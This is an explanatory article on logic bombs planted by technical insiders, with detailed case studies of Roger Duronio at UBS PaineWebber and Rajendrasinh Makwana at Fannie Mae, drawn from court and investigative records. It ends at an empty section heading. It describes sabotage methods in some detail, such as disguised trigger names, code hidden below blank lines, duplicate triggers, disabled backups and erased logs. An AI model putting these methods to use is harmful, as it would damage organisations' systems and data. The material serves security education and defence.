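# Logic bombs and delayed sabotage by technical insiders

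## What is a logic bomb?

A logic bomb is code hidden in a computer system that stays inactive until a chosen condition is met, then does harm. The official US definition, in the *logic bomb* entry of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also requires that someone inserted the code on purpose. A programming error that crashes a system on a certain date is therefore not a logic bomb, although the two can look alike from the outside. The condition is called the trigger, the code that does the damage is the payload, and the time between planting and trigger is the dormant period. People often call a logic bomb a "time bomb" when its trigger is a date or time. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) treats the time bomb as a type of logic bomb that may go off once or at regular intervals.

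Outsiders plant logic bombs too, often inside a virus, but the best-known prosecutions concerned insiders at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, the mortgage company Fannie Mae and the engineering group Siemens. Insiders are current or former employees or contractors who misuse access the organisation gave them. Developers of AI models also depend on trusted technical staff, but how far the older cases apply to them is an open question.

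Keeney and colleagues examined 49 incidents of insider sabotage from 1996 to 2002 for the US Secret Service and the CERT security program at Carnegie Mellon University. In one of them, a system administrator at a defence manufacturer had built the firm's computer network alone and resented his shrinking role. He moved the software that supported manufacturing processes onto a single server and intimidated a co-worker into handing over the only backup tapes. After the firm fired him for abusive treatment of his colleagues, a logic bomb he had already planted deleted the last copy of the software. The company put its loss at more than $10 million and laid off some 80 people. The researchers took their cases from news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and warn that incidents companies kept quiet may differ.

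### Viruses, backdoors, licence locks and plain deletion

A virus is defined by how it spreads. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a primer for the US Congress, uses a federal appeals court's definition, under which a virus migrates from computer to computer and attaches itself to the operating system of each one it enters. A logic bomb does not need to spread and may stay on one server for its whole existence. A program can be both, since a virus can carry a payload set to run on a certain date.

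A backdoor is an unauthorised way into a system known only to the person who installed it. One employee in the *Insider Threat Study* secretly created remote-access accounts in the names of his supervisor, the chief financial officer and the vice president of sales. After his dismissal, he logged in through those accounts unnoticed for two weeks before he attacked. He had to log back in to give the commands himself, whereas a logic bomb carries out commands the insider gave in advance.

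Licence locks are harder to tell apart from logic bombs because the code may be identical. The difference is whether the customer was told about the lock and agreed to it. Software vendors routinely write programs that stop working after a set date unless the customer pays for a key that resets the clock. *The Danger With Time Bombs* (Grosdidier, 2011), a lawyer's article for the process industries, explains that customer and vendor can lawfully agree to this in a contract, which should state when the software will shut down. Without such an agreement, the vendor may be breaking the computer-damage law. In *North Texas Preventive Imaging v. Eisenberg*, a 1990s lawsuit, a customer complained that an update disk supplied after the original sale contained disabling code meant to force the customer into a new licence for medical imaging software. The court let the claim go forward and ordered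 the defendants not to withhold the disks that reset the clock.

Some insiders delete files immediately instead of setting a logic bomb to do it later. One company disabled a software engineer's access just before firing him but overlooked a connection that he had opened from home earlier in the week. He went home, found the connection still live and deleted several critical files from the manufacturing application. The company lost more than four hours of production and reloaded its data from a backup. When sabotage follows a firing this closely, the fired employee is the obvious first suspect.

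### The working parts

In slides for the Black Hat security conference, Belani and Jones (2007) divided the UBS PaineWebber code into a trigger, a payload, a delivery mechanism that put it on other machines and a persistence mechanism that started it again after a restart. Three terms from system administration help explain these parts. A script is a file of commands that the computer carries out in order, and administrators write scripts for routine chores. A scheduled job is a script or program that the computer runs automatically at a set time, usually with a tool called cron on Unix systems. Root access is full administrative control over a Unix computer, including the ability to read, change or delete anything on it.

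The payload can be the same file deletion that administrators do every day, but applied to everything. The trigger tests whether a date has arrived or an event has happened. A scheduled job can do this, or a small program that keeps running and checks the condition repeatedly.

Delivery matters when the insider wants to damage many machines at once. Large organisations give their administrators tools for making the same change on hundreds of computers, and those tools can distribute harmful code as easily as a legitimate update. Persistence matters because a restart stops every running program. Code included in a computer's start-up instructions runs again when the computer comes back on.

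Not every logic bomb needs all four parts. A bomb meant for one server needs no delivery. If it is inside a program that the company starts every day, it also needs no separate means of surviving a restart. The *Insider Threat Study* describes an insider who altered his employer's main product, a communication interface between networks, so that it would insert a stray letter at random places in the data it transmitted. Because the change was part of the product, it needed no separate means of delivery or of surviving a restart. He set it to take effect more than six months after he had left.

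Another case shows how a scheduled job can outlast the first repair. After a Unix network administrator was reprimanded, his company disabled his accounts. He came in on the next business day to resign, but first he got to restricted workstations, logged in as root and planted a time bomb. Several days later it deleted all the files on three servers. The company took five days to recover with the help of outside consultants. Two days after that, the files were deleted again. On their second visit, the consultants found a script on the three servers, scheduled to run at 3 a.m. every Wednesday, which they had left in place when they first restored the data. The company estimated its total loss at $237,550.

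### Dates, events and absences

A date is the simplest trigger. The insider picks a day, and the code runs when the computer's clock reaches it. The drawback for the insider is having to guess the right day, since the code will run even if he hasn't left by then or no longer wants the damage.

An event trigger responds to something that happens on the system. TechTarget's *logic bomb* entry lists the launch of a particular program and the deletion of a particular record, such as an employee's. In *United States of America v. Michael Thomas*, Judge Gregg Costa (2017) describes a case in which the trigger was a system restart. Thomas ran information technology at ClickMotive, a software and web-hosting company in Texas, and was angry that the company had fired his friend. He spent a weekend deleting files and disabling backups. He also changed one setting in the service that checked employees'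 identities when they connected from outside, so that the remote connection would fail when a colleague next restarted the system, which Costa calls "a common and foreseeable maintenance function". The court used the term "time bomb", although the sabotage involved no clock and hardly any code.

The third type of trigger is the absence of something expected. NordVPN's *Logic bomb* entry, a security vendor's glossary page, gives the example of an accounting program that periodically checks the payroll for a certain employee and deletes records once the name has been missing for some time. In the later case at the manufacturer Eaton, the trigger depended on the state of the insider's own user account. This type overlaps with event triggers, since the removal of a name is itself an event. But an insider who uses an absence does not need to predict when his employer will dismiss him, because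 the dismissal leads to the removal of his name or account, which sets off the payload. Such code could also go off by mistake, for instance after a payroll error.

### Why wait?

Because a logic bomb is delayed, the person responsible may not have touched the system for months when the files disappear. An investigator who starts from the moment of failure won't find that person using the system. Records from the day the code was planted would help, if the company still has them.

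The delay also gives the insider time to leave. Thomas entered ClickMotive's office on a Sunday evening with another employee's credentials, set his trap, and left a resignation letter for the company to find the next day. An insider normally loses his access when he leaves. Keeney and colleagues found that in 31% of their cases the employer had already disabled the insider's access before the attack, so he had to find another way in. Closing an account does not remove code the insider has already planted.

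Delayed damage can also look like an ordinary fault. Schneier (2019), in *Insider Logic Bombs*, describes spreadsheets at Siemens that crashed after a certain date; each time, the company paid the contractor who had built them to fix them. Whether the damage looks accidental depends on what the payload does. At Thomas's trial, ClickMotive employees and outside experts testified that neither a normal malfunction nor a beginner's mistakes would explain any of the problems they had seen. A logic bomb can also be used to frame someone else. One insider in the *Insider Threat Study* put a logic bomb on his employer's system and forged a log entry to show that his supervisor had downloaded it. The bomb never went off, but he pointed to it as evidence that the supervisor had caused a network crash.

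Waiting also has disadvantages for the saboteur. A colleague may find the code while it is dormant, and an insider who has left and lost his access can no longer repair or disable it.

### The ordinary safeguards

Companies usually write and test programs on development servers and run their business on production servers. This separation improves security because a programmer who can change only the development servers needs someone else to put his code into production. This protection fails when one person has access to both. Keeney and colleagues describe a programmer who was given administrator access even though administration was not his job. He used it to plant a logic bomb that cut customers off from the organisation's systems.

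Change control requires staff to record changes to working systems and get approval before the changes take effect. Software can support this by keeping earlier versions of each file and alerting someone when a file changes. In code review, a second person reads the proposed change before anyone accepts it. A company may have change control without code review, because a manager can approve a change without reading the code. An administrator with root access can bypass both by editing a production server directly. Two-person control is stricter and requires at least two authorised people to watch over a task, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. A small technical team may not have a second person who understands the work well enough to do this.

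Logs are a computer's records of logins, commands and changes. They are often the only way to connect a person with an act from months before, but someone with root access can alter or delete them. An insider in the same study inserted malicious code into his organisation's programs, then switched off security settings and erased the log files to hide his identity. Logs are much better evidence if copies are kept on a machine that the administrator cannot alter.

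Backups limit the damage unless the insider has already sabotaged them. Thomas deleted 625 files of backup history and the automated commands for future backups. If a bomb stays dormant for months, the full backups the company makes during that time may also contain it.

### Intentional damage to a protected computer

American prosecutors can charge this conduct under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, the government must prove that the defendant knowingly caused the transmission of a program, information, code or command to a computer and, as a result, intentionally and without authorisation impaired the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. It must also prove that the computer was protected.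 The law protects computers that banks and the federal government use, and any computer "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication", which includes practically every business computer.

Berris points out that the transmission must be knowing and the damage intentional, so carelessness is not enough. Courts have read "transmission" broadly, applying it to code on a physical disk and, in a 2002 case, to code that a defendant inserted into a computer system and that later reached hand-held computers.

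A first offence carries a maximum of ten years in prison if it caused one of several listed harms, including losses of at least $5,000 within a year or damage to ten or more protected computers within a year. Otherwise, the maximum is generally one year. The law also covers attempts and judges them by the harm they would have caused if completed, so a person whose logic bomb is discovered before its trigger date can still face the ten-year maximum.

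Thomas tried an obvious defence for an insider, that his job authorized the damage. He had full access to the system, and his duties sometimes required him to delete data and take machines offline. He argued that since he had authority to "damage" the system in that sense, nothing he did to it as an employee could be "without authorization". The appeals court rejected this, noting that on his reading the law would not cover any employee whose duties included deleting files. The test is whether the person had permission for the particular act of damage. The court upheld Thomas's conviction. His sentence was the four months he had already spent in custody, three years of supervised release and $131,391.21 in restitution.

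## How did Roger Duronio's code reach more than 1,000 UBS PaineWebber computers unnoticed?

Roger Duronio, like Thomas at ClickMotive, had legitimate control of the computers he damaged. He was a Unix systems administrator at UBS PaineWebber in Weehawken, New Jersey, and could reach the brokerage's entire network from the office or home. From about November 2001 he built a logic bomb on that network and used a central server to copy it to branch offices across the United States. It began deleting files at 9:30 a.m. on Monday 4 March 2002, ten days after he resigned.

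Duronio's job gave him the access he needed to spread the code without breaking in. Dozens of colleagues had the same root password, which later made it hard to prove who had done it.

### The bonus dispute

Duronio had a base salary of $125,000 and could earn an annual bonus of up to $50,000. He expected the full bonus in 2002 but received $32,500, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2006). The shortfall was $17,500, although reporters at the trial usually put it at about $15,000.

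In *Ex-Boss Describes Sys Admin's Anger During PaineWebber Sabotage Trial*, Gaudin (2006) reported for the trade magazine InformationWeek on how Duronio's supervisor, Rajeev Khanna, described the dispute to the jury. In 2000 Khanna had obtained a $10,000 raise for Duronio, who had complained about his cash flow. By the autumn of 2001 a weak market had shrunk the money available for bonuses. Duronio managed a few people and took part in some of the conversations about cutting their bonuses, so he had reason to expect a smaller bonus himself months before the company paid it. This fits the prosecution's claim that he started building the code in November.

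On 22 February 2002, the day bonuses were paid, Duronio told Khanna that he would start packing unless he got a written contract for his pay by the end of the day. Khanna asked his supervisor and the human resources department for one but could not get it. When Khanna returned, Duronio had already packed his things in a box. By then, according to the government, the code was on the main server in Weehawken and on servers in about 370 branch offices.

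### Four parts with ordinary names

Keith Jones, the government's forensic expert, reconstructed the code, which was only 50 to 70 lines long. Belani and Jones explain in their slides how each of its four parts worked.

The trigger was a small program that ran continuously and checked the computer's clock. If the month was not March, April or May, it slept for ten days and checked again. During those months, it checked whether the day was Monday and, if not, slept for a day. On a Monday it checked every hour until nine o'clock, then every minute until 9:30, when it started the payload. The first Monday in March 2002 was the 4th, and the stock market opened at 9:30. Jones concluded that the trigger would also delete files at 9:30 on each remaining Monday until the end of May.

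The payload was the standard Unix command for deleting files, applied to every file on the machine. Duronio's code copied the command and added one letter to the copy's name, and the trigger ran the copy.

Duronio wrote a script on a central server that went through a list of branch machines. On each machine, it installed the trigger program, made the renamed delete command and started the trigger. The script also added a short instruction to a startup file that normally launches a file-sharing service, so that the trigger would start whenever the computer did.

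These parts were hard to notice because they looked like normal system files. The trigger's name resembled that of a background logging service, so an administrator would have seen it as one more service in the list of running programs. The delivery script's name suggested a network scan. Opening the trigger file would not have helped much, because Duronio had compiled it from readable source code into machine instructions. The trigger was also inactive nearly all the time, so it did not slow the computer down.

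The delivery script installed the trigger twice on each machine and gave the duplicate a name that suggested a routine system change. According to InformationWeek's *Prosecutors*, Assistant U.S. Attorney Mauro Wolfe told the jury in his closing argument that the duplicate was there so one trigger would still go off if someone found and deleted the other.

The timings in the slides suggest that the duplicate had another advantage. A trigger that tested the month on 25 February would have waited until 7 March and missed the chosen Monday. The duplicate, which the script set to start at 9:30 on Friday 1 March, would have tested once a day, including at exactly 9:30 on Monday.

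The date the code went out to the branches is less certain. SANS's *Information Ordnance*, an article by an analyst who reviewed the case, places the distribution just before New Year 2002, when most of the technical staff were on holiday. If so, the code stayed dormant on the branch servers for about two months. But the article's dates may not be reliable, because it says Duronio resigned a few months before the attack, and he actually left ten days before it. The indictment says only that he constructed the program between about November and February.

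### A bet on the share price

Duronio also tried to make money from the damage by buying put options on the stock of UBS AG, the brokerage's parent company. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell shares at a fixed price by a certain date. If the market price falls below that price, the buyer can sell shares for more than they are worth, or sell the option itself at a profit. Otherwise, the option expires worthless and the buyer loses what he paid.

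According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2002), prosecutors charging Duronio counted 318 put option contracts, which cost about $21,762 and expired on 15 March, eleven days after the attack. Each contract covered 100 shares, so he had options on 31,800 shares at about 68 cents a share. Each dollar that UBS shares fell below the strike price would have been worth $31,800 to him, so a fall to five dollars below it would have brought in $159,000. Options close to expiry are usually cheap because the share price has little time to move, so someone who knew the date of a disaster in advance could buy many of them for a small sum.

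At the trial, Secret Service agent Gregory O'Neil gave higher figures of 330 contracts and $23,025.12. The extra 12 contracts were options on other companies, such as Merrill Lynch and Citigroup. Gaudin (2006), in *UBS Trial*, quotes his testimony that 96% of the options were against UBS, or about 318 of the 330.

Duronio had never bought put options before that February. He paid for them by cashing out a retirement account of about $20,000 that he shared with his wife. He went to his broker's office on the day he resigned, and the broker, Gerard Speziale, testified that Duronio said something like "God knows what I can do to get even." Under cross-examination, Speziale said he was not quoting Duronio word for word. According to Wolfe's figures, Duronio bought 20 options on the day he resigned and 307 in the few days before the attack, including 187 on Friday 1 March.

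The attack disrupted the American brokerage for days, but its parent company's share price stayed stable, so Duronio lost everything he had put into the bet.

### The morning of 4 March

Elvira Maria Rodriguez, who was responsible for keeping the branch servers stable, was on a weekly conference call when her computer beeped at 9:30. HispanicJobSite's *Nightmare On Wall Street*, a repost of a report on her testimony, describes what followed. Her screen showed "cannot find" and then froze. When she looked at her phone, 60 calls had come in at once. About 8,000 brokers were unable to trade for a day or more, and another 9,000 employees could not use their desktop computers. Some reports combined these numbers and reported 17,000 brokers.

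At first, restoring the servers from backup failed because they went down again within minutes. While trying to bring back a main server, Rodriguez noticed that the system hung every time it ran a delete command with an unfamiliar name. Her team renamed the command so that the bomb could not find it, and when they restarted the server, it kept its files. Duronio's disguise had made the repair easier, since staff could disable his copy of the delete command without touching the real one they needed for their work.

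The team then made the same change at all the branches. Some servers took 30 to 60 minutes to restore, but two-thirds took close to two hours, or up to six if something went wrong. UBS sent 200 IBM technicians to its branches and assigned 400 to 500 of its own employees to the recovery. About 20% of the servers had no backup tapes, according to InformationWeek's *UBS Trial Puts Insider Security Threats At Center Stage*, and some damaged servers never fully recovered.

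UBS spent $3,146,289 on the recovery, including almost $2 million on technical consultants, about $900,000 on hardware and about $260,000 on investigators. The company never disclosed how much business it lost.

For two or three years afterwards, Rodriguez took critical servers offline ahead of every 4 March in case some of the code had survived. But the trigger in Jones's slides tested for a Monday in spring, not a particular date or year, so in 2003 a surviving copy would have gone off on Monday 3 March.

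Accounts differ on how many machines the bomb hit. Prosecutors said Duronio planted it on some 1,000 of about 1,500 networked branch computers, and Jones concluded that it ran on more than 1,000. Reporters at the trial wrote that the attack took down about 2,000 servers. In a handout for their talk, Belani and Jones describe a network of "over 2,000 important servers", so the reporters' figure may be closer to the size of the whole network. It may also include servers that stopped working for other reasons during the outage.

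"More than 1,000" is the safer figure because the government used it in the charges and its expert, Jones, defended it under oath. But Jones did not examine every machine, and he analysed only 16 of the more than 70 backup tapes that investigators had from the affected branch servers.

### How investigators traced the code

Root is a single account on a Unix computer. If several administrators share its password, the record of a root command does not show which of them ran it. But administrators often log in under their own names before switching to root, and the computer records the switch. Jones used that record and three others to connect the root activity with Duronio's home.

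| Record | Who kept it | What it connected |
|---|---|---|
| Home-connection records | Verizon, Duronio's internet provider | His home address with the internet address his computer was using |
| Remote-access records | UBS | That internet address and his user name with a UBS server |
| Login records | UBS | His user name with the start and end of a session on a server |
| User-switching records | UBS | A user name with a change to another account, such as root |

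In one example from the slides, Duronio's account logged in to an administration server through the remote-access gateway at 3:08 p.m., and the user-switching record shows a switch to another account at 3:09. O'Neil told the jury that the trail from Duronio's home matched the dates and times when someone had planted or changed the code.

Verizon's records were the only ones of the four sets that a UBS administrator could not reach, but Verizon had none for several of the dates on which the code changed. For those dates, prosecutors had to depend on records that the culprit could have altered. Rafael Mendez, who had been in charge of network services at UBS, agreed that a root user with specialised tools could edit the remote-access records.

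Investigators also found the code in Duronio's house in Bogota, New Jersey, which 14 Secret Service agents searched for four hours on 21 March 2002. Gaudin reports that, according to O'Neil, a folded sheet of paper on the bedroom dresser had the trigger's source code printed on it. O'Neil recognised the tests for Monday and 9:30, and the name of the altered delete command. The agents took away four computers and later found the same file on two of the hard drives. Jones testified that the 25 lines on the computers matched the printout exactly (Gaudin, 2006, *Forensics Expert Attempts To Link UBS Attack And Defendant*).

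This evidence did not depend on any UBS record, and a stolen password would not easily explain it. Duronio's script had sent the branches only the compiled program, so having the readable source code suggests a connection with whoever wrote it.

### The case for the defence

Duronio's lawyer, Chris Adams, argued that someone else had used his client's name and password. He told the jury that an internal audit in January 2002 had found that 40 administrators could get root access with the same password. UBS's systems also let two people log in at the same time under one user name. In his closing argument, reported in Network Computing's *Defense* (2006), he said that a single password opened the remote-access system, the main server and the development servers. Jones had told jurors that the culprit needed a password at several stages, but if Adams was right, this requirement ruled out far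 fewer suspects than it seemed to.

Rodriguez, a prosecution witness, gave an example of how loosely people used root access. When the attack began, she stepped out of her office and checked what was happening on the network through a root session that another administrator had left open on an unattended computer, without entering a password of her own.

Opinions differed on UBS's security. Adams read to the court from the company's internal review of the attack, which said that "productivity outweighed security" and that the security group lacked power and resources. Jones said after the verdict that he thought the company's security was strong (Network Computing, *Verdict's In*, 2006). Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, pointed out that sharing a root password was common because Unix systems had historically had only one root account. UBS's practice was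 therefore less unusual than it might seem, but it still made it harder to tell from the records who had used root.

The home-connection records were the best evidence against the claim that someone had impersonated Duronio, because a colleague using his password from elsewhere would normally have connected from a different internet address. Missing Verizon records weakened this evidence for some dates, so the printout and the files on his home computers became more important.

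Adams also pointed to another administrator, a friend of Duronio's. Investigators had found two short fragments of the malicious code on one of this man's work computers, in swap space, a part of the disk that a computer uses when it needs extra memory. He had helped to repair the network after the attack, and handling the code during that work could have left the fragments there. @Stake, a security firm that UBS hired days after the attack, examined his computers and thought it unlikely that he was directly involved. Gaudin reports that the Secret Service interviewed him for an hour or two, treated him as a witness and did not seize his work computers. UBS later dismissed him and disposed of his workstation. The innocent explanation is plausible, but Duronio's experts could no longer check it against the original machine.

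The backup tapes were incomplete as well. According to Bank Systems & Technology's *Defense Witness In UBS Trial Says Not Enough Evidence To Make Case*, the defence's forensic expert, Kevin Faulkner, testified that he had 6.5 gigabytes of data from a central server that could hold up to 30. At one point his software prompted him for a second tape that did not exist. He would have preferred forensic images, which are exact copies of everything on a disk and can contain more than a backup. He added that root users could edit many of the logs, and that logs do not record everything.

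Jones had testified the week before. When Adams questioned him about the tapes, Jones said that copying the damaged disks would not have done much good after the bomb had deleted their files. Adams also pressed him on having only a quarter of the pieces of the puzzle for the central server. TaoSecurity's *Signs of Desperation from Duronio Defense Team* (2006) quotes the exchange. Jones answered that if the puzzle was of a boat, he had enough pieces to see the boat. When Adams said he might be missing other boats around it, Jones replied that a second boat would not remove the first.

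Both had a point. More data could not have removed the link Jones had found between Duronio's account and the code, but it might have shown that someone else had also worked on the code or had used Duronio's account. The "quarter" figure is also uncertain because it compares the surviving data with the size of the disk, and nobody established how full the disk had been.

Some other objections concerned how investigators had handled the evidence. The printout had an identifiable fingerprint that did not belong to Duronio or either of the agents who had handled it, and O'Neil did not know whose it was. The Secret Service copied the home computers' drives at its office instead of at the house, and found the code only afterwards. Karl Kasper, who led @Stake's investigation, had signed evidence forms with his professional pseudonym, John Tan. In InformationWeek's *Can You Ever Trust A Hacker?*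 (2006), he said he had kept the evidence in locked containers rated for classified documents and had recorded who handled it. Adams also suggested that Cisco, which UBS had hired to test its network that month, might have accidentally caused the outage.

In his closing argument, Adams accused the government of planting the printout. Wolfe answered that UBS, Jones, the Secret Service and the prosecutors would all have had to conspire to frame Duronio. He also said that the defence's theories contradicted each other, since hackers, a colleague, Cisco and the Secret Service could not all be to blame. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because a defendant can raise doubt without settling on one alternative.

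The prosecution's case was strong because several kinds of evidence pointed to Duronio. UBS's records linked the code to his account, and a search found the source code in his house. He had also spent his retirement savings on options, which shows that he expected UBS shares to fall within days but does not prove that he wrote the code. If a colleague had stolen his password, that might explain the UBS records, but it would not explain the source code in his house or his bet against the company.

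### The verdict and the appeal

On 19 July 2006, the jury found Duronio guilty of one count of securities fraud, for the options, and one count of computer fraud, for the logic bomb. It acquitted him of two counts of mail fraud. In December, Judge Joseph Greenaway sentenced him to 97 months in prison, the top of the advisory range of 78 to 97 months, and ordered him to pay UBS $3.1 million in restitution.

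A federal appeals court upheld the convictions and the sentence on 9 February 2009. McKee (2009) wrote the court's brief opinion, *USA v. Duronio*, which does not set a precedent. Its opening line wrongly describes the convictions as "mail fraud and computer fraud". Three days later, McKee's *Order Amending Opinion* (2009) corrected a mistake in a sentence about a witness but left the opening line unchanged.

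Duronio's first argument was that the case should have ended before trial because UBS and its contractor had destroyed a former colleague's hard drives. Greenaway had rejected this, and the appeals court agreed with him. It found that UBS and its contractor had acted independently of the government, which did not have ready access to the drives. Even if the company counted as part of the investigation, the defence had not shown bad faith. The court did not say what was on the drives, so it left open whether they could have helped Duronio.

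Duronio also wanted the judge to give the jury a special instruction because prosecutors had not called the colleague he blamed, who had refused to speak to the defence. The appeals court said that either side could have subpoenaed the colleague to testify. It accepted that a lawyer would be reluctant to call a witness without interviewing him first, but held that this did not make the colleague unavailable. The court also rejected Duronio's complaints about the prosecutor's closing speech.

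The sentence depended partly on the size of the loss. Duronio argued that the judge should have subtracted the value of the computers UBS bought for the recovery, because UBS had kept using them. McKee wrote that the judge did not have to subtract it. Duronio also claimed that the judge had punished him twice by adding one increase for the sophistication of the crime and another for abuse of trust. The court disagreed because the first increase covered the skill he needed to write the bomb and install it secretly, while the second covered his misuse of the access his employer had given him.

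## Why was the Fannie Mae script found only by chance?

UBS PaineWebber learned of Duronio's code when it began deleting files. An engineer at the mortgage company Fannie Mae found a logic bomb 94 days before its trigger date because he happened to scroll to the bottom of a file that seemed to be working normally.

Rajendrasinh Makwana, a Unix engineer at Fannie Mae's data centre in Urbana, Maryland, had planted the script. He was an Indian citizen on a US work visa, employed by the consulting firm OmniTech, and had worked full time at Fannie Mae since 2006. He had root access to the company's servers and belonged to a group that wrote scripts for them. Fannie Mae owned or guaranteed about $3 trillion in home loans, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Former Fannie Mae worker accused of planting virus* (2009), and its regulator had taken it over in September 2008 after heavy mortgage losses.

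### The earlier script

On 10 or 11 October 2008, Makwana made a mistake in a script, which changed settings on the Unix servers without his supervisor's authority. FBI agent Jessica Nye wrote in *Criminal Complaint*, the sworn account that led to his arrest, that this script was not malicious. He still lost his job over it. After the trial, U.S. Attorney Rod Rosenstein called it a serious and costly error, according to The Frederick News-Post's *Fannie Mae computer sabotage nets prison time* (2010).

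Fannie Mae did not dismiss Makwana at once, but let him keep writing scripts for about two weeks and forbade him to put them on the servers. In principle, this ban should have prevented the logic bomb, which was a script he put on a server. But he could still get root access on a development server, and he was one of only 10 to 20 people with access to the production server from which the bomb would run. Nye mentioned no technical block, so the ban was probably just an instruction.

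It may also have warned him that his job was about to end. He did not seem surprised when a manager told him that it was his last day.

### 24 October by the clock

Nye pieced together Makwana's last day, a Friday, from interviews and computer logs.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00–1:30 p.m. | Fannie Mae ended Makwana's work there |
| About 2:00 p.m. | Makwana emailed OmniTech about his dismissal |
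| 2:00–2:30 p.m. | Fannie Mae told him to hand in his badge, laptop and other equipment by the end of the day |
| 2:53 p.m. | Someone logged in to the development server with his user name, from his laptop, and gained root access |
| 3:01–3:32 p.m. | Someone browsed the web from the same laptop under his user name |
| About 4:30 p.m. | The laptop's last recorded activity |
| About 4:45 p.m. | Makwana handed in his badge and laptop |
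| Late evening | Fannie Mae's procurement department ended his computer access |

Makwana's access ended late partly because he was a contractor. The procurement department controlled access for contractors' staff and also told OmniTech of the dismissal, so different parts of the company were responsible for dismissing him and closing his account. Nye did not explain why closing the account took until the evening. CRN's *Fannie Mae Servers Targeted By Logic Bomb* cited her affidavit in reporting that his access ended at 10 p.m. or later, but she gave no hour.

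The long evening delay, which attracted press attention, probably made no difference. The code was in place by the time Makwana handed in his laptop, and Nye reported no activity under his name after that. The earlier gap of about an hour and a half between his dismissal and the 2:53 login did matter, because the login would have failed if Fannie Mae had closed his account before the manager spoke to him. Brian Cleary of Aveksa told CRN that the case was a failure to govern access and that companies should automate the process. Cleary had a commercial interest in this view because Aveksa sold access-control software, but the timeline supports him.

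Faster removal of access would not stop an insider who plants his code while he still has the job, as Duronio did before he resigned. Makwana had two weeks' warning that he was in trouble and could have planted the code then, but the records suggest that he waited until he had lost the job.

Fannie Mae had trouble with a dismissed worker's access again five years later. Sathish Kumar Chandhun Rajendran worked there on a government website where homeowners could check whether they qualified for a change to their mortgage. After losing his job in August 2013, he repeatedly logged in to the site's servers with administrator credentials and disabled its eligibility tool with live commands, leaving no dormant code behind. He pleaded guilty in 2014. *Former Government Employee Pleads Guilty to Accessing Government Website Servers Without Authorization* (2014), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for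 the Eastern District of Virginia, put the damage at $30,000 to $70,000. Prosecutors did not say whether the credentials were his own or shared, so the company may have closed his personal account and missed another way in.

### Below a page of blank lines

Makwana's code was inside a legitimate script that ran on the production server every morning at 9:00. The script checked the connections between Fannie Mae's servers and their storage. Each server should have had two working paths to the storage network, so that it could still reach its data if one failed.

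The added lines came at the end of this script, after about a page of blank lines. An engineer who opened the file would have seen the familiar commands, then empty space, and had little reason to keep scrolling. Nye thought the gap was there to hide the code.

Fannie Mae's own schedule started Makwana's code every day, so unlike Duronio, he did not have to build a program that kept running and restarted with the computer. Each time, the code checked the date and stopped unless it was 31 January 2009. It did this at least four times before it was discovered, without causing an error. The storage check kept working, so the engineers who depended on it had no fault to investigate.

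Only the code that started the bomb was on the production server. The destructive files were in a new folder on the development server, and the code would have copied them across on the trigger date. The bomb depended on both servers, so anyone who replaced the daily script or cleared out the folder during the 99 days it had to stay dormant would have disabled it, perhaps without knowing it was there.

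The code was also readable text, unlike Duronio's compiled trigger, so any Unix engineer who reached the bottom of the file could see that something was wrong.

### What would have happened on 31 January

According to Nye, the code would first have switched off engineers' alerts about machine problems for 61 minutes. It would then have spread to all of the company's servers, including the backup and emergency servers. On each one it would have blocked logins and erased the logs, including the record of Makwana's session on 24 October. Anyone who tried to log in would have seen "Server Graveyard".

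The code would then have overwritten the company's data with zeros and destroyed the backup software, so engineers would have had to reinstall each server's operating system before restoring anything. Finally, it would have turned the servers off and disabled remote power-on, so staff would have had to go to the data centres. A second run from another server would have caught machines that the first had missed. Nye mentions three runs in her closing summary but describes only two in detail.

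The trigger date was a Saturday, and she gave no reason for the choice. Makwana chose only the day, because the script he used as a host set the hour.

Fannie Mae's engineers expected the code to cause millions of dollars in damage and to reduce or shut down operations for at least a week. *Fired Engineer at Fannie Mae Accused of Planting Malware Time Bomb* (Prince, 2009) attributed this estimate to Nye, who was repeating what the engineers had told her and did not show how they had reached it. To the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Thwarting an Internal Hacker*, a figure in the millions seemed low. As a rough comparison, UBS spent about $3.1 million recovering from a logic bomb that hit more than 1,000 machines. At the same cost per machine, recovering 4,000 servers would have cost Fannie Mae as much as $12 million, not counting lost business.

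All of these figures assume that the code would have worked, but nobody ran it, and the description of its effects comes from reading it. The code might have failed on some servers or stopped early. If Makwana wrote all of it that afternoon, he had about an hour and a half, and Fannie Mae had just dismissed him over a faulty script. Even a partial success could have been very expensive, because the engineers would have had to check every machine.

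The number of servers is also uncertain. Nye wrote that Fannie Mae had about 4,000. *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison* (2010), released after the trial by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, gave the number as almost 5,000. Prosecutors did not explain the difference, which may come from a later or broader count.

### The engineer who scrolled down

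On Wednesday 29 October, a senior Unix engineer opened the daily script and scrolled past the blank lines. Nye, who identified the engineer only as SK, wrote that SK found the code "only by chance". Schneier also attributed the discovery to luck. Neither explained why SK had the file open. If he was repairing or updating it, the discovery was partly a result of routine maintenance.

SK found the code by chance because nothing at Fannie Mae required anyone to look at the end of that file. The company's monitoring reported machines that had problems, and no machine had one. Its logs had recorded the root session on the development server, but apparently nobody read them until SK found the code. When he looked at the logs for 24 October, he noticed Makwana's user name immediately. Root sessions were normal for a Unix engineer, but this one was unusual because Makwana had lost his job an hour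 earlier. A check of everything he had touched on his last afternoon might therefore have exposed the code by the next working day. An automatic comparison of the daily script with an approved copy would also have shown the extra lines, but Nye mentioned no such alert.

It is hard to say how lucky the company was. The script was set to stay dormant for more than three more months, and another engineer might have opened it in that time. But the storage check was working, so the file might also have gone unread until February.

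On the day of the discovery, staff removed and archived the whole script. They locked down access to the servers while they looked for other malicious code and the person responsible, and preserved the logs and both of the servers involved. About a week after Makwana's dismissal, engineers checked all 4,000 servers and all the legitimate scripts twice, then repaired the daily script. The response cost more than $5,000, enough for the ten-year maximum to apply.

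### From the logs to Makwana

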